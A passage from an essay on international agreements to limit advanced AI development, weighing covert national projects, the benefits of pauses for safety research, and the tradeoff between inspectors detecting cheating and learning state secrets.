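| A party withdraws openly for other reasons | 13% |
| There was never a deal | 50% |

The first four rows add up to 24 per cent, which is slightly too high because some cases overlap. The table also leaves out accidents with AI that the agreement permits. In this example, covert projects do more damage when they are found than when they stay hidden, because their discovery can destroy the agreement. A procedure that let the parties expose a project, remove its chips and keep the agreement in force would reduce the risks in both the first and second rows.

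The comparison depends mostly on the last row. With these inputs, the deal lowers the overall risk as long as the risk without it is above about 4 per cent. The comparison also depends on how dangerous a collapse of the deal would be. Tom Davidson's warning about "dry tinder" implies that a late collapse, with huge stocks of chips ready for use, could be more dangerous than never having had a deal. If such a collapse led to serious harm 80 per cent of the time, open withdrawal alone would account for a risk of 21 per cent.

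However, even a deal that later fails buys time for safety research. In Gan's simulation, a 12-month pause by both countries cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 per cent, and a 24-month pause cuts it to 7 per cent. These figures assume that all danger ends when the first country completes its most advanced system, perhaps because that system protects everyone. If the second country's programme remains dangerous until it finishes too, the 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79 per cent. The benefit of a pause therefore depends heavily on whether the danger ends once the first country finishes, and better detection would not change that.

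### Whether undetectable cheating defeats the agreement

Critics of arms control for AI argue that an agreement is worth little if a party can break it undetected. A country that suspects a rival of cheating has a motive to cheat as well, so suspicion alone can start a race. More monitoring may not solve this problem. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring must reveal enough to show compliance but not so much that it endangers the country under inspection. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their theory to AI, which will have both military and civilian uses that outsiders can hardly tell apart. It therefore considers arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed, though it also argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose.

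An article in War on the Rocks adds that the problems make each other worse, using a US-Chinese agreement to declare large training runs in advance as its test case. Inspectors with better analytical tools will detect more violations but also learn more secrets. If the parties then restrict what inspectors see, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the deal can cite it to demand more monitoring. Gan's model leaves out this interaction because it counts the resources monitoring uses but not the secrets it reveals.

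One reply to the critics is that an agreement can deter cheating without catching every cheater. On Gan's payoffs, a one-in-three chance of detection would be enough to make cheating a bad bet. Another is that the deal should be compared with having no deal, not with perfect compliance. In the worst case, a party is certain to cheat and nobody can ever detect it. With the other illustrative inputs unchanged, covert projects would then cause serious harm 25 per cent of the time, but the deal would still reduce the overall risk if the risk without it were above about 39 per cent. Even that deal would therefore be better than none if the risk of a race is 75 per cent, as the AI Futures Project estimates, but not if it is 10 per cent.

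This reply treats all serious harms as equally bad, but governments may not, so two of them could agree on every probability in these tables and still disagree about signing the deal. If a government mainly fears that humanity will lose control of AI, a rival's small hidden project adds modestly to a danger that the deal greatly reduces. But a government that mainly fears domination by its rival would see an undetected project as the worst outcome, worse than a race it might win.

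The terms of the agreement also affect that fear. The AI Futures Project asks whether the United States and China should also agree to limit weapons based on advanced AI. If they did, one could gain a military advantage by developing such weapons in secret, but if they did not, they might end up in an arms race that could destroy the planet. A stricter limit makes open competition less dangerous but makes successful cheating more valuable, so deterring it requires a higher chance of detection.
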